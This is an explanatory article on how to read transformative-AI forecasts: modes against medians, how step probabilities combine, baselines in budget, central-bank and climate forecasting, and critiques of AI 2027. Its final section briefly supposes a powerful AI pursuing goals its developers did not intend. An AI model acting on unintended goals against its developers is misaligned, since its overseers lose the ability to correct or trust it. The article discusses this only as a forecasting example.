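# Baseline and best-case scenarios in transformative AI forecasting

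## Storylines and probabilities

Transformative artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters try to predict when it will arrive, how fast, and what will follow. Some give probabilities, while others write a storyline, which is a dated sequence of events offered as one way the future could go. Readers tend to treat the best-known storyline as the baseline, meaning the future to expect. That can be a mistake even when the storyline is careful, because it may be the most likely single path, which can still be quite unlikely, or a best case in which many favourable conditions hold together. Telling these apart takes elementary probability theory and careful definitions.

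In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the industrial revolution. Because that comparison leaves much to judgment, he added a more detailed version with alternative conditions. An AI system would count if it could do, unaided, everything that human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It would also count if it could perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its wages. AI-based surveillance or weapons would qualify too if they mainly drove the transition. The term is broader than artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine able to do any intellectual task that a person can. A system that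 far outdid humans in a few branches of science but was poor at everything else might transform the world without being general.

Karnofsky conceded that even the detailed version was far from precise. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, later reported that most people who meet the short definition misunderstand it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a comparison of earlier definitions, argues that nobody has spelled out what would count as change on the scale of the industrial revolution. The choice of milestone can move a forecast by decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field for the research organisation RAND, cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task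 and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They add that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because the first is forecasting a capability and the second its economic consequences.

### Why forecasters write storylines

Most serious discussion of the future of AI is abstract, but *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) gives a concrete history of each year. Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, then took it as given and wrote a history of 2023 that followed from it, and so on to 2026. One of his reasons for working forwards was that most authors start from an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas real events aren't arranged to reach an ending. Another reason for the exercise was that working through a concrete example can show a possibility to be more or less plausible than it seemed.

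Writing in detail was also uncomfortable for Kokotajlo. He had to invent a good deal, and asking at each point what would really happen made it "painfully obvious how little I know about the future". He quoted the researcher Buck Shlegeris, who wanted someone to write down world GDP for every year until an explosion in machine intelligence, and who admitted that he could not produce even one consistent version except a ridiculously fast one. Gaps like this are easy to miss in a general discussion, which doesn't have to date each event. Writing *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, a later scenario, prompted closer research that changed some of the views in the story.

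In an interview (Sun, *Daniel Kokotajlo*), Kokotajlo said that most fiction aims to entertain or to prove a point, while a scenario forecast at least tries to predict what will happen. Like fiction, storylines attract readers. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the group's material for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) in an engaging style, and national newspapers were still covering the group's forecasts nine months later.

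Scenario planning is a related practice in which planners compare how a strategy would fare in several futures, without needing to think any of them likely. Convergence Analysis, a research group that recommends the method for AI governance, describes a scenario as a combination of values for important features of the world, such as the date of AGI or the difficulty of making it safe. Three dates and three levels of difficulty give nine scenarios. A storyline like Kokotajlo's follows one combination through time and fills in the other details.

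### Storyline, distribution and conditional forecast

Consider an invented milestone, an AI system that can do the whole job of a professional software engineer. A forecaster could write about it as a storyline:

> In March 2029 an American company releases such a system. By the autumn most large banks are using it, and in 2030 Congress passes a tax on automated labour.

The same forecaster could give a probability distribution, which spreads belief over all the dates on which the milestone might arrive:

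> There is a 10% chance that such a system exists by the end of 2028, a 50% chance by the end of 2032 and a 90% chance by the end of 2045.

Or the forecaster could give a conditional forecast, a prediction of what follows if a stated condition holds:

If the United States and China agree to cap the computing power used to train AI, the chance of transformative AI by the end of 2032 is 20%.

The storyline includes details missing from the distribution, such as banks and a tax, but it gives no probabilities. A forecaster can make the conditional forecast without claiming that the two governments will agree, and can without contradiction think an agreement very unlikely.

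To turn a conditional forecast into an overall one, a forecaster also needs a probability for the condition and a forecast for the case where it fails. Suppose the forecaster gives the agreement a 25% chance, and puts the chance of arrival by the end of 2032 at 20% with it and 60% without it. The overall chance is then 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 60% = 50%, which is the figure in the distribution. Quoting only the 20% or only the 60% would misreport this forecaster's view.

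Sarma and colleagues want more forecasts to be conditional, because knowing only that an event has a 20% chance gives a decision-maker little idea of whether a given policy would change that chance. Storylines can be conditional too, though not always explicitly. If a story opens with two governments signing an agreement, the rest of the story depends on that agreement, which the author may think is unlikely.

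### Mode, median and mean

A distribution over dates contains more detail than most people want, so forecasters summarise it with a single number. Three such numbers are common, and for AI milestones they can differ greatly. The mode is the most likely value, the median has half of the probability on each side, and the mean is the average of all values weighted by their probability.

Take a milestone that may come in one year but could take fifteen, with these probabilities:

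| Years until arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 25% | 55% |
| 6 | 20% | 75% |
| 10 | 15% | 90% |
| 15 | 10% | 100% |

The mode is one year, because its row has the highest probability, 30%. The median is three years, because the running total passes 50% there. The mean is 0.30 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.20 × 6 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.10 × 15 = 5.25 years. The distribution is right-skewed, meaning that its long tail is on the side of later dates. This shape is natural for technology, since a milestone that has not yet arrived cannot arrive before today but can be late by almost any amount.

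A storyline built around the mode would have the milestone arrive next year, which is the single most likely date, even though the same forecaster gives a 70% chance that it comes later. *AI 2027* is an example, since 2027 is its authors' most likely year for AGI but their medians are somewhat later.

The mean is also a problem because the milestone may never arrive. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the earlier views of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Around 2021 he put transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. The remaining third covers everything after 2100, including never. If "never" has any probability, the mean waiting time is infinite, while the median stays at 2060. This is a good reason to quote medians, and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, reports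 most likely years and median dates but no means.

### The probability of several steps

Besides its dates, the example above has the banks adopting the system and Congress passing a tax, and the story comes true only if all of it happens. A claim that several things are all true is a conjunction, which is never more probable than any one of its parts. If the tax has a 10% chance, the whole story has at most a 10% chance, however likely the rest is.

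The chain rule gives the exact figure. For three steps A, B and C,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

The probability of a storyline is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each conditional on all the earlier steps having happened. If the steps are independent, meaning that whether one happens doesn't affect the chance of another, their unconditional probabilities can be multiplied instead. For example, a storyline with three independent steps that are each 80% likely has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, or about 51%.

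Steps in a real storyline are rarely independent. A release of the system makes adoption by banks more likely, and adoption by banks makes a tax more likely. If the first step has an 80% chance, the second 90% given the first, and the third 95% given both, the chance that all three happen is about 68%. If each of three steps has an overall chance of 80%, the chance that all three happen is between 40% and 80%, however the steps depend on each other. It reaches 80% only if the steps all succeed or fail together. It can't fall below 40% because each step fails 20% of the time and the failures add up to at most 60%.

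A small chance of failure at each step becomes a large one over many steps. Convergence Analysis gives the example of a 1% chance of catastrophe each year. The probability of getting through a hundred years in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37%, which leaves about a 63% chance of catastrophe within that century.

Kokotajlo writes each year of a scenario by taking the previous year as given, which follows the order of the chain rule of probability but leaves out the multiplication. He wrote in 2021 that he expected the real world to diverge quickly from his account, and he claimed only that he knew of no equally detailed alternative that was clearly more plausible. A scenario can meet that standard and still be very unlikely, because there are so many possible paths. In a study described by Convergence Analysis, Kilian and colleagues listed 14 features of the AI future with a total of 47 possible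 values, which gives 15,116,544 combinations. The combinations are not equally likely and some make little sense, but even one that was a thousand times likelier than the average would have a probability below one in ten thousand.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the group that wrote the scenario tried to choose what it thought most likely on the main points, such as timing and government involvement, but had to fill in details that it knew were individually unlikely.

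### What a reader is entitled to infer

Readers who see one storyline without the distribution behind it will probably treat it as what to expect. It may be the most likely single path, or it may be a fast case, which is how Alexander presented *AI 2027* in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Other storylines describe what the author hopes for, or recommend a course of action, as *AI 2040: Plan A*, from the same group, does. All of these can read much the same, with dates, named institutions and a confident present tense.

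In January 2026 the AI Futures Project objected that several newspaper articles had implied that its members were confident of 2027, and had then compared the old most likely year with newer medians as if they were the same quantity. In the table above, that comparison would set a mode of one year against a median of three, so a forecast that had not changed would appear to have moved two years later.

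An unlikely storyline can still be useful. Sarma and colleagues compare AI scenarios with military planning for a crisis over Taiwan, where planners prepare for plausible and serious events without first agreeing on how probable they are. This comparison supports preparing for a storyline, but readers need other reasons to believe it.

Sarma and colleagues record a disagreement on that question. Supporters of detailed scenarios argue that detail forces critics to say which step they find implausible, while sceptics reply that individually plausible steps can add up to an implausible whole. The review covers both positions in a single sentence in an appendix, without references, and does not settle the matter. Sarma and colleagues disclose that the review is not systematic and that language models drafted most of the text, with researchers directing and checking. Their summary of the dispute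 is reasonable, and simple arithmetic shows that the two positions are compatible. Asking critics to name an implausible step works well when a critic gives some step a 5% chance, because the critic can name that step and argue about it. A critic who gives each of three independent steps an 80% chance has no such step to name, but should still expect the story to fail about half the time. Sceptics should also give numbers, because "plausible" covers a wide range, and three independent steps at 98% each make a whole that is 94% likely.

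## What forecasters mean by a baseline

Forecasters use "baseline" for the storyline or projection they compare others with. The word has four common senses, and a projection can be a good baseline in one sense and a bad one in another.

The baseline is often a forecaster's central expectation, the middle of their probability distribution, usually given as a median. A single outcome can hardly show that a median is wrong, but a long run of outcomes on the same side of a forecaster's medians can show that the medians are off.

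Other forecasters use "baseline" to mean the single most likely path. Even that path is usually improbable, so its failure to come true is only weak evidence against the forecast. The forecaster was mistaken only if another equally detailed path was more likely when the forecast was made.

A baseline can also be a reference path that assumes no new policy, which makes it a conditional forecast. It is wrong only if events would have gone differently under the old laws, and that is hard to check once the laws have changed. The forecaster in the previous section gave transformative AI a 60% chance by the end of 2032 without an agreement between the United States and China, and a 50% chance overall. A no-new-policy baseline would use the 60%, and a central expectation would use the 50%.

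Finally, an organisation may adopt a planning case so that its staff work from the same assumptions. Adopting a planning case involves no claim about how likely it is, so events can't refute it. It can still be a bad choice, for example if its parts contradict each other, or if plans that succeed in it would fail in other reasonably likely futures.

### The US budget baseline

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates the cost of proposed laws for the US Congress. It compares each proposal with a baseline, which projects revenue and spending on the assumption that current laws generally stay as they are. CBO doesn't try to predict what Congress will do next, because if the baseline included a probable tax cut, the bill that enacted the cut would seem to cost nothing.

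CBO aims for the middle of the range of possible outcomes under existing law, so its baseline is a central expectation conditional on the law staying the same. Congress changes the law so often that CBO warns actual outcomes are "almost certain to differ" from its projections, even if the projections are perfectly accurate about existing law.

For example, most of the 2017 tax cuts for individuals were due to expire at the end of 2025, and CBO's baseline had them expire, although few people in Washington expected Congress to let that happen. In July 2025 Congress made most of them permanent in a budget act. In its next outlook, CBO (2026) estimated that this act had added $4.7 trillion to projected deficits, while higher tariffs had reduced them by $3.0 trillion. With some smaller changes, the total for 2026 to 2035 rose by only $1.4 trillion, or 6%, so comparing just the two totals would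 hide how much had changed.

For this reason, CBO sorts its revisions into legislative, economic and technical ones. Only the economic and technical revisions count against the earlier forecast. AI scenario writers could likewise record which departures from a storyline came from new policy and which came from a wrong view of the technology.

"No new policy" can mean that current law stays as written or that current policies continue. The Concord Coalition, which campaigns on the federal budget, points out in *Understanding the CBO Baseline* that the baseline follows current law. *An Update on the Federal Budget Outlook* (Auerbach and Gale, 2026) reports federal debt of 175% of GDP in 2056 under current law, and 211% if Congress extends temporary tax provisions and maintains government services.

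Even the current-law path doesn't follow current law exactly. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget explains in *Separating "Current Law" from A "Do Nothing" Baseline* that CBO assumes spending will continue after the government reaches its legal borrowing limit, and that Congress will keep funding agencies every year. Without the second assumption, a bill to change the caps on future spending would appear to have no effect, since there would be no future spending to cap. These assumptions make the baseline more useful for estimating what bills would cost.

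### The Bank of England's fan charts

Until 1996 the Bank of England published its inflation forecast as a line with a shaded area around it. Readers focused on the line, and many mistook the edges of the shading for limits on inflation. The Bank then switched to a fan chart, which uses bands of fading colour to show the probability of each range of outcomes. *The Inflation Report projections* (1998), by the Bank economists Britton, Fisher and Whitley, explains that the central projection is the mode and that the chance of inflation matching it may be small. The darkest band, which contains the central projection, has a 10% chance of containing inflation at any given date, and all the bands together have a 90% chance.

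Three numbers determine the shape of the fan for a given date: the most likely value, the degree of uncertainty and the skew. The Bank based its initial estimate of uncertainty on its forecast errors over the previous ten years, and the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, could adjust that estimate. For the skew, the staff reran an economic model under each alternative assumption, multiplied the resulting change in inflation by the probability that the committee gave to that assumption, and added up the results. The total is the gap between the mean and the most likely value. For instance, if a spending boom would raise inflation by one percentage point and has a 30% chance, the mean is 0.3 points above the most likely value.

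A risk of this kind arose in 1997, when several building societies became banks and their members received windfalls. The Bank's central view was that people would spend only a small part of the money in the first year. It thought that if this was wrong, they were much more likely to spend more than less.

The Bank drew its skewed distribution by joining two halves of bell curves with the same peak and different widths. If the standard deviation is σ₁ below the peak and σ₂ above it, then

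mean − mode = √(2/π) × (σ₂ − σ₁)

P(outcome above the mode) = σ₂ / (σ₁ + σ₂).

With σ₁ at 1 percentage point and σ₂ at 1.4, the mean is about 0.32 points above the mode, and inflation has a 58% chance of exceeding the central projection.

In August 2024 the gap between the mean and mode of the Bank's inflation forecasts affected how people read its decision to cut interest rates. The news service MNI, in *Skew in the forecasts the most surprising part of today's communication* (2024), gave the modal forecasts as 1.7% in two years and 1.5% in three, and the means as 2.0% and 1.8%. The most likely path was therefore clearly below the Bank's 2% target, although the two-year mean was on it.

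The fan also depends on an assumption about policy. In 1998 the Bank assumed that short-term interest rates would not change, and more recently it has used the path implied by financial markets. In *Central reservations*, a speech by a member of the committee, Taylor (2026) argues that the market path has been a very poor predictor of rates. He says that the Bank's forecast errors from February 2025 to February 2026 were persistently on one side, and he partly blames this assumption. Persistent errors on one side are the right kind of evidence against a central forecast, but forecasts made a few months apart share many of the same shocks, so they are far from independent tests. Over a longer record, Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, found that the inflation fans were relatively well calibrated, meaning that outcomes fell in the bands about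 as often as they should. The fans for economic growth were less well calibrated.

In April 2026, when conflict in the Middle East had made energy prices very uncertain, the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) gave three scenarios and no central projection. Taylor warned that people tend to wrongly assume that the middle scenario of three is central. The middle scenario, B, had a more persistent energy shock than markets expected. When Taylor constructed the path that the Bank would traditionally have published, it lay between A and B. Scenario C was at roughly the 95th percentile for energy prices. He also argued that a central forecast exists even when it is unpublished, because staff have to know what a scenario departs from before they can write it. In its July report, the Bank returned to a central projection, with risks tilted towards higher inflation.

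### Energy scenarios with and without a target

The International Energy Agency, which advises mostly rich countries on energy, publishes several scenarios and says that none is a forecast. In the 2025 edition of its *World Energy Outlook*, the Current Policies Scenario is based only on measures already in force and on cautious assumptions about how fast new technology spreads. The Stated Policies Scenario adds measures that governments have formally proposed but not yet adopted. Oil demand keeps growing to 2050 under current policies and levels off around 2030 under stated policies. As with the US budget, the result depends a good deal on what counts as existing policy.

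In its Net Zero Emissions by 2050 Scenario, the IEA assumes that the energy sector emits no net carbon dioxide in 2050 and works out what would have to happen first. The path would be wrong if following its steps failed to produce that result or if some of the steps were impossible, but it isn't a failed forecast if the world doesn't follow it. The gap between this scenario and the policy-based ones shows how much governments would have to change, and there is no particular reason to think the midpoint is likely.

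### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

For years, readers of climate research treated something close to a worst case, rather than a best case, as the baseline. Around 2011, modelling groups prepared four greenhouse gas pathways, the Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), so that climate scientists could run their models on the same inputs. The number in each name is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre, and the pathways range from RCP2.6, with deep emission cuts, to RCP8.5. For RCP8.5, the modellers assumed a large population, slow technical progress, heavy coal use and no climate policy. Its emissions were near the top of the range even among published scenarios without climate policy.

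Researchers studying the effects of warming then began to call RCP8.5 "business as usual". The label had some basis, because RCP8.5 left out climate policy. But scenarios with much lower emissions left it out too, and in ordinary speech "business as usual" means what will happen if nobody does anything special. People thus came to treat one extreme no-policy path as representative of all of them, and then as the expected future.

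Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, asked scientists and journalists to stop presenting the worst-case emissions scenario, RCP8.5, as the most likely one. They argued that it would need about a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century, which is more than some estimates of recoverable coal, whereas global coal use may already have peaked and clean energy had become much cheaper. They estimated warming of around 3°C by 2100 under the policies of the time, against nearly 5°C under RCP8.5. They also thought that overstating the danger could make the problem seem hopeless. Researchers could still use RCP8.5, in their view, but should label it as an unlikely worst case and run more plausible pathways beside it.

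Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) replied in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* that total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of those in RCP8.5, a closer match than any other RCP. They also argued that RCP8.5 was the best match up to the middle of the century under current and stated policies, and that its emissions in 2100 were still highly plausible. They concluded that it remained a useful tool for assessing physical risks over the next few decades.

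The match with the past is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the pathways had barely separated by 2020. Even RCP2.6, with the deepest cuts, was only about 7% off. Hausfather and Peters objected in a second article that the match for the decades after 2020 depended on high emissions from land use. Fossil fuel emissions were already below RCP8.5, and the gap widened in the IEA's scenarios. Schwalm and colleagues stood by their conclusion. Part of this dispute is about the meaning of "baseline", because a pathway can be a sensible planning case for flood defences without being the expected future. But the two sides also disagreed about how much carbon dioxide the world would emit. Hausfather and Peters had the better case on that question, since a fifteen-year match is little evidence of how much coal the world will use in 2080.

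The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, largely came to agree with them. In its 2021 report on climate science, it kept the successor to RCP8.5, called SSP5-8.5, among its main scenarios but noted that experts considered emissions that high to be unlikely. In its 2022 report on cutting emissions, the IPCC cited both sides and judged that high-end scenarios had become considerably less likely but could not be ruled out. It said that RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 were not typical business-as-usual projections. It also noted that strong natural feedbacks could produce the same warming from lower emissions, which is a good reason to keep studying the high end. In the scenarios since designed for the next round of climate modelling, the highest pathway is below SSP5-8.5.

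### Three sets of AI scenarios

*AI 2027* has one main storyline, but several organisations have published sets of AI scenarios without choosing among them. In June 2026 the UK's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, published *AI Scenarios 2030*, a set of five. AI progress slows in two of them, continues in two and accelerates sharply in one. The report leaves the likelihood of each scenario out of scope. In its foreword, the government's chief scientific adviser hopes that officials will use the set as a "shared baseline", so the baseline here is a planning case made up of five storylines.

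It is also a reference path in one respect, because it includes no policy intervention by the UK government, so that officials can test policies against the scenarios. Other governments do act. In the Augmented Growth scenario, for example, international standards keep most AI systems secure. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), an earlier set that the Government Office for Science developed in 2023, uses the same approach and states that it is implausible for the UK government to do nothing before 2030. It also deliberately leaves out mostly benign futures. Readers can learn from its five scenarios what problems might arise without action, but cannot conclude that a good future is improbable.

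Counting scenarios doesn't give their probabilities either. For the earlier set, the office took two extremes for each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations, and removed the implausible or incoherent ones, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five that were most diverse and informative. That is a good way to choose test cases, but two slow scenarios out of five don't imply a 40% chance of slow progress. The five scenarios in the new set aren't mutually exclusive, and the office expects the real future to contain elements of each. Readers can assume that the office finds each one plausible. The key findings also include a few actual forecasts, such as that AI systems will probably be more autonomous by 2030.

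The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, uses the word differently. Its *The future of AI* describes five scenarios, each with two endings and its own "baseline assumptions". In Plateau, these include a hard ceiling on AI capabilities, while in Big AI they include highly capable AI agents that still need human oversight. The two scenarios can't both be the expected future, so "baseline" here just means a scenario's premises, which readers can explore but have no reason yet to believe. The centre also says there is no business-as-usual scenario, because existing AI is enough to change work and culture. This is a claim about likelihood and needs separate evidence.

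Researchers at the Centre for Future Generations built the set from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. The researchers discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest. They say they left out futures with powerful, freely downloadable models and no large-scale misuse because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because such futures are unlikely. So a future's absence from the set is not evidence against it. The researchers considered giving likelihoods but decided not to, because they wanted policymakers to think about each possibility.

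*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, describes three scenarios for the US economy to 2030 without assigning them probabilities. Its model projects output, wages and unemployment from assumptions about AI, such as how many tasks it affects and how widely firms use it. GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3% higher in the substantial one and 32% higher in the extreme one.

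The baseline in those figures is a hypothetical economy without AI. Nobody expects that economy, and it serves only to isolate the effect of AI. In the extreme scenario, wages in cognitive occupations, such as management and office work, end 11.5% below where they would have been without AI. This doesn't mean they fall 11.5% from today's level, because wages would also have changed without AI.

Readers may well mistake the substantial scenario for a forecast because it is the middle one of three. When Korinek and colleagues fed the median answers from a survey of 10,980 US adults into the model, the result came out close to that scenario. This is evidence of what the public expects, and the public may be wrong. It is also only a rough summary of opinion, since putting the median of each answer into a model does not generally give the median of the results. The extreme scenario isn't an upper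 limit, because the paper leaves out rapid advances in robotics and some of the ways AI research could speed itself up. It also leaves out catastrophic risks and financial crises. The model's wage and unemployment figures are conditional on assumptions about how many tasks AI affects and how fast it spreads.

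## Why a chain of most likely steps is not the central expectation

A writer who wants a storyline to serve as a central expectation may build it from the most likely event at each step. The result can be far from the middle of the range of possible futures, even though each step is a sensible guess. Such a story has no surprises and usually moves too fast, and its plot can change if the writer lists the options differently.

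In *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, describes the method of *AI 2027* as imagining the most plausible next step at each step. He warns that anyone who has planned a software project or a bike shed this way knows how badly it can turn out. Planning this way leads to the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take.

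Eli Lifland described a looser method in his AXRP interview in August 2026. The group wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail, but never worked out exactly what it was optimising for. To choose the AIs' goals, it wrote down several hypotheses and used the one it thought most likely. It did much of its forecasting of computing power early and put those numbers more or less straight into the story. A later forecast of how fast AI would go from automating coding to far outdoing humans at all mental work influenced the spacing of the milestones. The group changed little, though, because changing the story's speed by then would have taken a lot of work. Lifland also said that the group tried not to just write the most likely thing at each point, because the result would be too normal.

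### A story without surprises

Lifland's example was a 3% chance each month that something extreme happens. A writer who considers one month at a time will always decide that nothing extreme happens, and will be right about 97% of the months. But if the months are independent, then over two years

P(at least one extreme event) = 1 − 0.97^24 ≈ 52%.

Suppose an event has a 3% chance of happening each month, independent of the other months. A forecast built from the most likely outcome of each month leaves the event out. Over two years, however, the chance that it happens at least once is about 52%, so the forecast is wrong on this point slightly more often than not. If the monthly chance is 10%, the two-year chance rises to 92%, although its not happening is still by far the best guess for any given month.

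With the 3% figure, the number of extreme events in two years has this distribution:

| Extreme events in 24 months | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 48% |
| 1 | 36% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 3 or more | 3% |

Suppose an extreme event has an independent 3% chance of happening in each month of a two-year scenario. The most likely number of events is zero, but the median is one, so a writer might want to include one. The writer then has to choose when it happens and what kind of event it is. The chance of exactly one event, in March of the second year, say, is 0.03 × 0.97^23, or about 1.5%, which is roughly 1/32 of the chance of no events. If there are ten equally likely kinds of event, the chance of one particular kind in that month and no other events is about 0.15%.

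Harms made the same point about *AI 2027*, which he called "unrealistically smooth". He listed the kinds of events that tend to happen in reality, such as tariffs on AI chips, a big terrorist attack, a war over Taiwan, or the discovery that an important chief executive is a criminal. Adding a couple of strange events would have made the scenario more realistic in one sense, because the real world is strange, but less realistic in another, because those particular events would probably not occur. Both can be true because the smooth story can be more likely than any one story with a surprise, while all the stories with surprises are together more likely than the smooth one.

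Lifland thought the group had probably included too few extreme events. He also saw why a writer would hesitate to add them, since critics can pick out a strange event and correctly say that it is very unlikely. But this is a weak objection to the story as a whole, because a story with no strange events would be unlikely too.

Surprises also change what happens after them. In his month-by-month comments, Harms thought it "decently likely" that Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, would be under at least a blockade by August 2027. He expected disrupted supplies and general chaos to slow AI development, and partly for that reason he thought September 2027 was too early for Agent-4, one of the later AI systems in the scenario. A writer who leaves out the blockade will probably get the later dates wrong too.

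### Adding up the most likely durations

Harms argued that surprises can slow progress by more than they can speed it up. His example of a surprise that speeds it up was a hardware breakthrough, and his examples of ones that slow it down were firm regulation and the collapse of civilisation. Even without dramatic events, the durations of steps are right-skewed, as arrival dates are.

To see how much this matters, suppose that a project has four steps, each of which can start only when the previous one is finished. Each step has a median duration of 12 months and follows a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve. The standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, is 0.7. In plain terms, there are about two chances in three that a step takes between 6 and 24 months. For one step,

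mode = 12 × e^(−σ²) ≈ 7.4 months

mean = 12 × e^(σ²/2) ≈ 15.3 months.

If a writer gives each of the four steps its most likely duration, 7.4 months, the forecast for the whole project is about 29 months. Adding the medians gives 48 months, and adding the means gives 61.

Means can always be added in this way, but modes and medians generally can't, so the 48 months isn't necessarily the median for the project. If the steps are independent, the sum has no simple formula. The Fenton–Wilkinson approximation replaces it with a single lognormal distribution that has the same mean and variance. The standard deviation of one step is about 12.2 months, so that of the total is twice as much, 24.4 months. The new σ and the median are then

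σ_total = √ln(1 + 24.4²/61.3²) ≈ 0.38

median = 61.3 × e^(−σ_total²/2) ≈ 57 months.

On this approximation, the chance of finishing within 29 months is about 4%, but the approximation is rough for extreme outcomes, so "a few per cent" is fairer. Even the most likely total, about 49 months, is well above the 29 months obtained by adding up the most likely duration of each step.

The opposite extreme is perfect correlation, where all four steps are fast or slow together and always take the same time as each other. The total is then just four times the length of one step:

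| | Independent steps | Perfectly correlated steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the four modes | 29 months | 29 months |
| Chance of finishing within 29 months | 4% | 24% |
| 10th percentile of the total | 35 months | 20 months |
| Median of the total | 57 months | 48 months |
| Mean of the total | 61 months | 61 months |
| 90th percentile of the total | 93 months | 118 months |

A fast finish is more likely when the durations of the steps are correlated. Any one step has a 24% chance of taking no longer than its most likely duration. With perfect correlation, if one step is that fast then they all are, so the chance for the whole project is also 24%. If the steps are independent, the chance that all four are that fast is 0.3%, though the project still has about a 4% chance of finishing within 29 months because a very quick step can make up for a slower one.

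Independence also makes at least one bad overrun more likely. Each step has a 16% chance of taking more than 24 months, twice its median, so with four independent steps there is about a 50% chance that at least one overruns this badly. Such an overrun adds at least a year to the project. A step is equally likely to finish in less than half its median time, but that saves only six to twelve months. That is why the project's median rises from 48 months to 57. If the steps are perfectly correlated, the chance of such an overrun stays at 16%, but all four steps overrun together, so the slowest outcomes are much slower.

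The durations of real steps in AI development are probably partly correlated. A shortage of chips or money would slow every step. If AI systems speed up AI research, a fast early step will tend to make the next one fast too. The forecaster may also have misjudged how hard the whole problem is, in which case all of the estimates are wrong in the same direction. If the logarithms of the durations have a correlation of 0.5, the median is about 52 months and the chance of finishing within 29 months is about 15%. People who think AI progress depends mostly on one underlying factor therefore have a reason to take the fast story more seriously, but even with perfect correlation its chance is about one in four.

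The gap also depends on how uncertain the steps are. With σ at 0.4 and independent steps, the modes add up to 41 months, while the median total is 51 months and the chance of finishing within 41 is 14%. Adding up the most likely durations gives only a small error when each duration is known quite precisely, but few people can estimate the steps to advanced AI that precisely.

Steps don't always happen one after another. If two of the steps in the example are independent and run side by side, the median wait is nearly 18 months when both have to finish, and about 8 months when they are alternative routes to the same result and either is enough. A step-by-step story that describes only one route can therefore be too slow, though it will usually be too fast when the steps have long right tails and there are few alternatives.

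The 4% figure doesn't apply to *AI 2027* itself, because the scenario's date did not come just from adding up the most likely steps. Schwarz's *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* reports that all the model-based forecasts behind the scenario had 2027 as one of the most likely years for superhuman coding, with medians of 2028, 2030 and 2033. The scenario's date was therefore close to the mode of the total, which is a much better choice of date than the sum of the modes of the steps. Harms found a similar gap between mode and median on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, where the most likely date for AGI was around the end of 2027 and the median was 2031. He predicted that the scenario would look too fast in hindsight because some unlikely event had happened.

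### How the grouping changes the most likely story

If each pixel in a 100-by-100 picture independently has a 51% chance of being black and a 49% chance of being white, the single most likely picture is completely black. It is about 10^85 times as likely as any particular picture with 4,900 white pixels, but there are roughly 10^3007 such pictures and only one that is all black. About 95% of the time, the picture has between 4,800 and 5,000 white pixels and looks like grey noise, so nobody should expect to see a black one.

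A storyline made of likely steps resembles the black picture, with each pixel standing for a detail of the plot. If neighbouring pixels tend to match, the picture has patches of black and white, but an all-black picture needn't be typical. It becomes typical only when the correlation is very strong. If all the pixels always match, the picture is completely black 51% of the time.

The comparison works best for stories with many uncertain details. A "typical set" is a region that contains nearly all of the probability. According to *HMC fails when you initialize at the mode* (2024), a statistics blog post, typical sets that hold 99% of the probability eventually exclude the mode as the number of dimensions grows. The post treats this as a safe rule with 100 dimensions but not with 10. A short storyline with a handful of uncertain points may therefore be fairly typical of what the writer expects,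 but *AI 2027* has far more uncertain points.

The writer of a storyline has to decide how to divide up the possibilities at each step, and that decision can change the plot. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that the first very powerful AI has the goals its developers intended, and a 10% chance of each of seven specific unintended goals. If the forecaster picks the most likely of these eight possibilities, the AI has the intended goals and the story probably ends well. With the same beliefs, the forecaster could instead start by asking whether the goals are the intended ones. The more likely answer is no, at 70%, so the story continues with one of the seven unintended goals.

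Splitting the good outcome can reverse the result again, because the ranking depends on how the outcomes are divided and there is no neutral way to divide them. An AI with the intended goals might obey its company, obey a government, follow a written set of principles or try to benefit everyone. If those four versions are equally likely, each has a probability of 7.5%, which is lower than the probability of any of the unintended goals.

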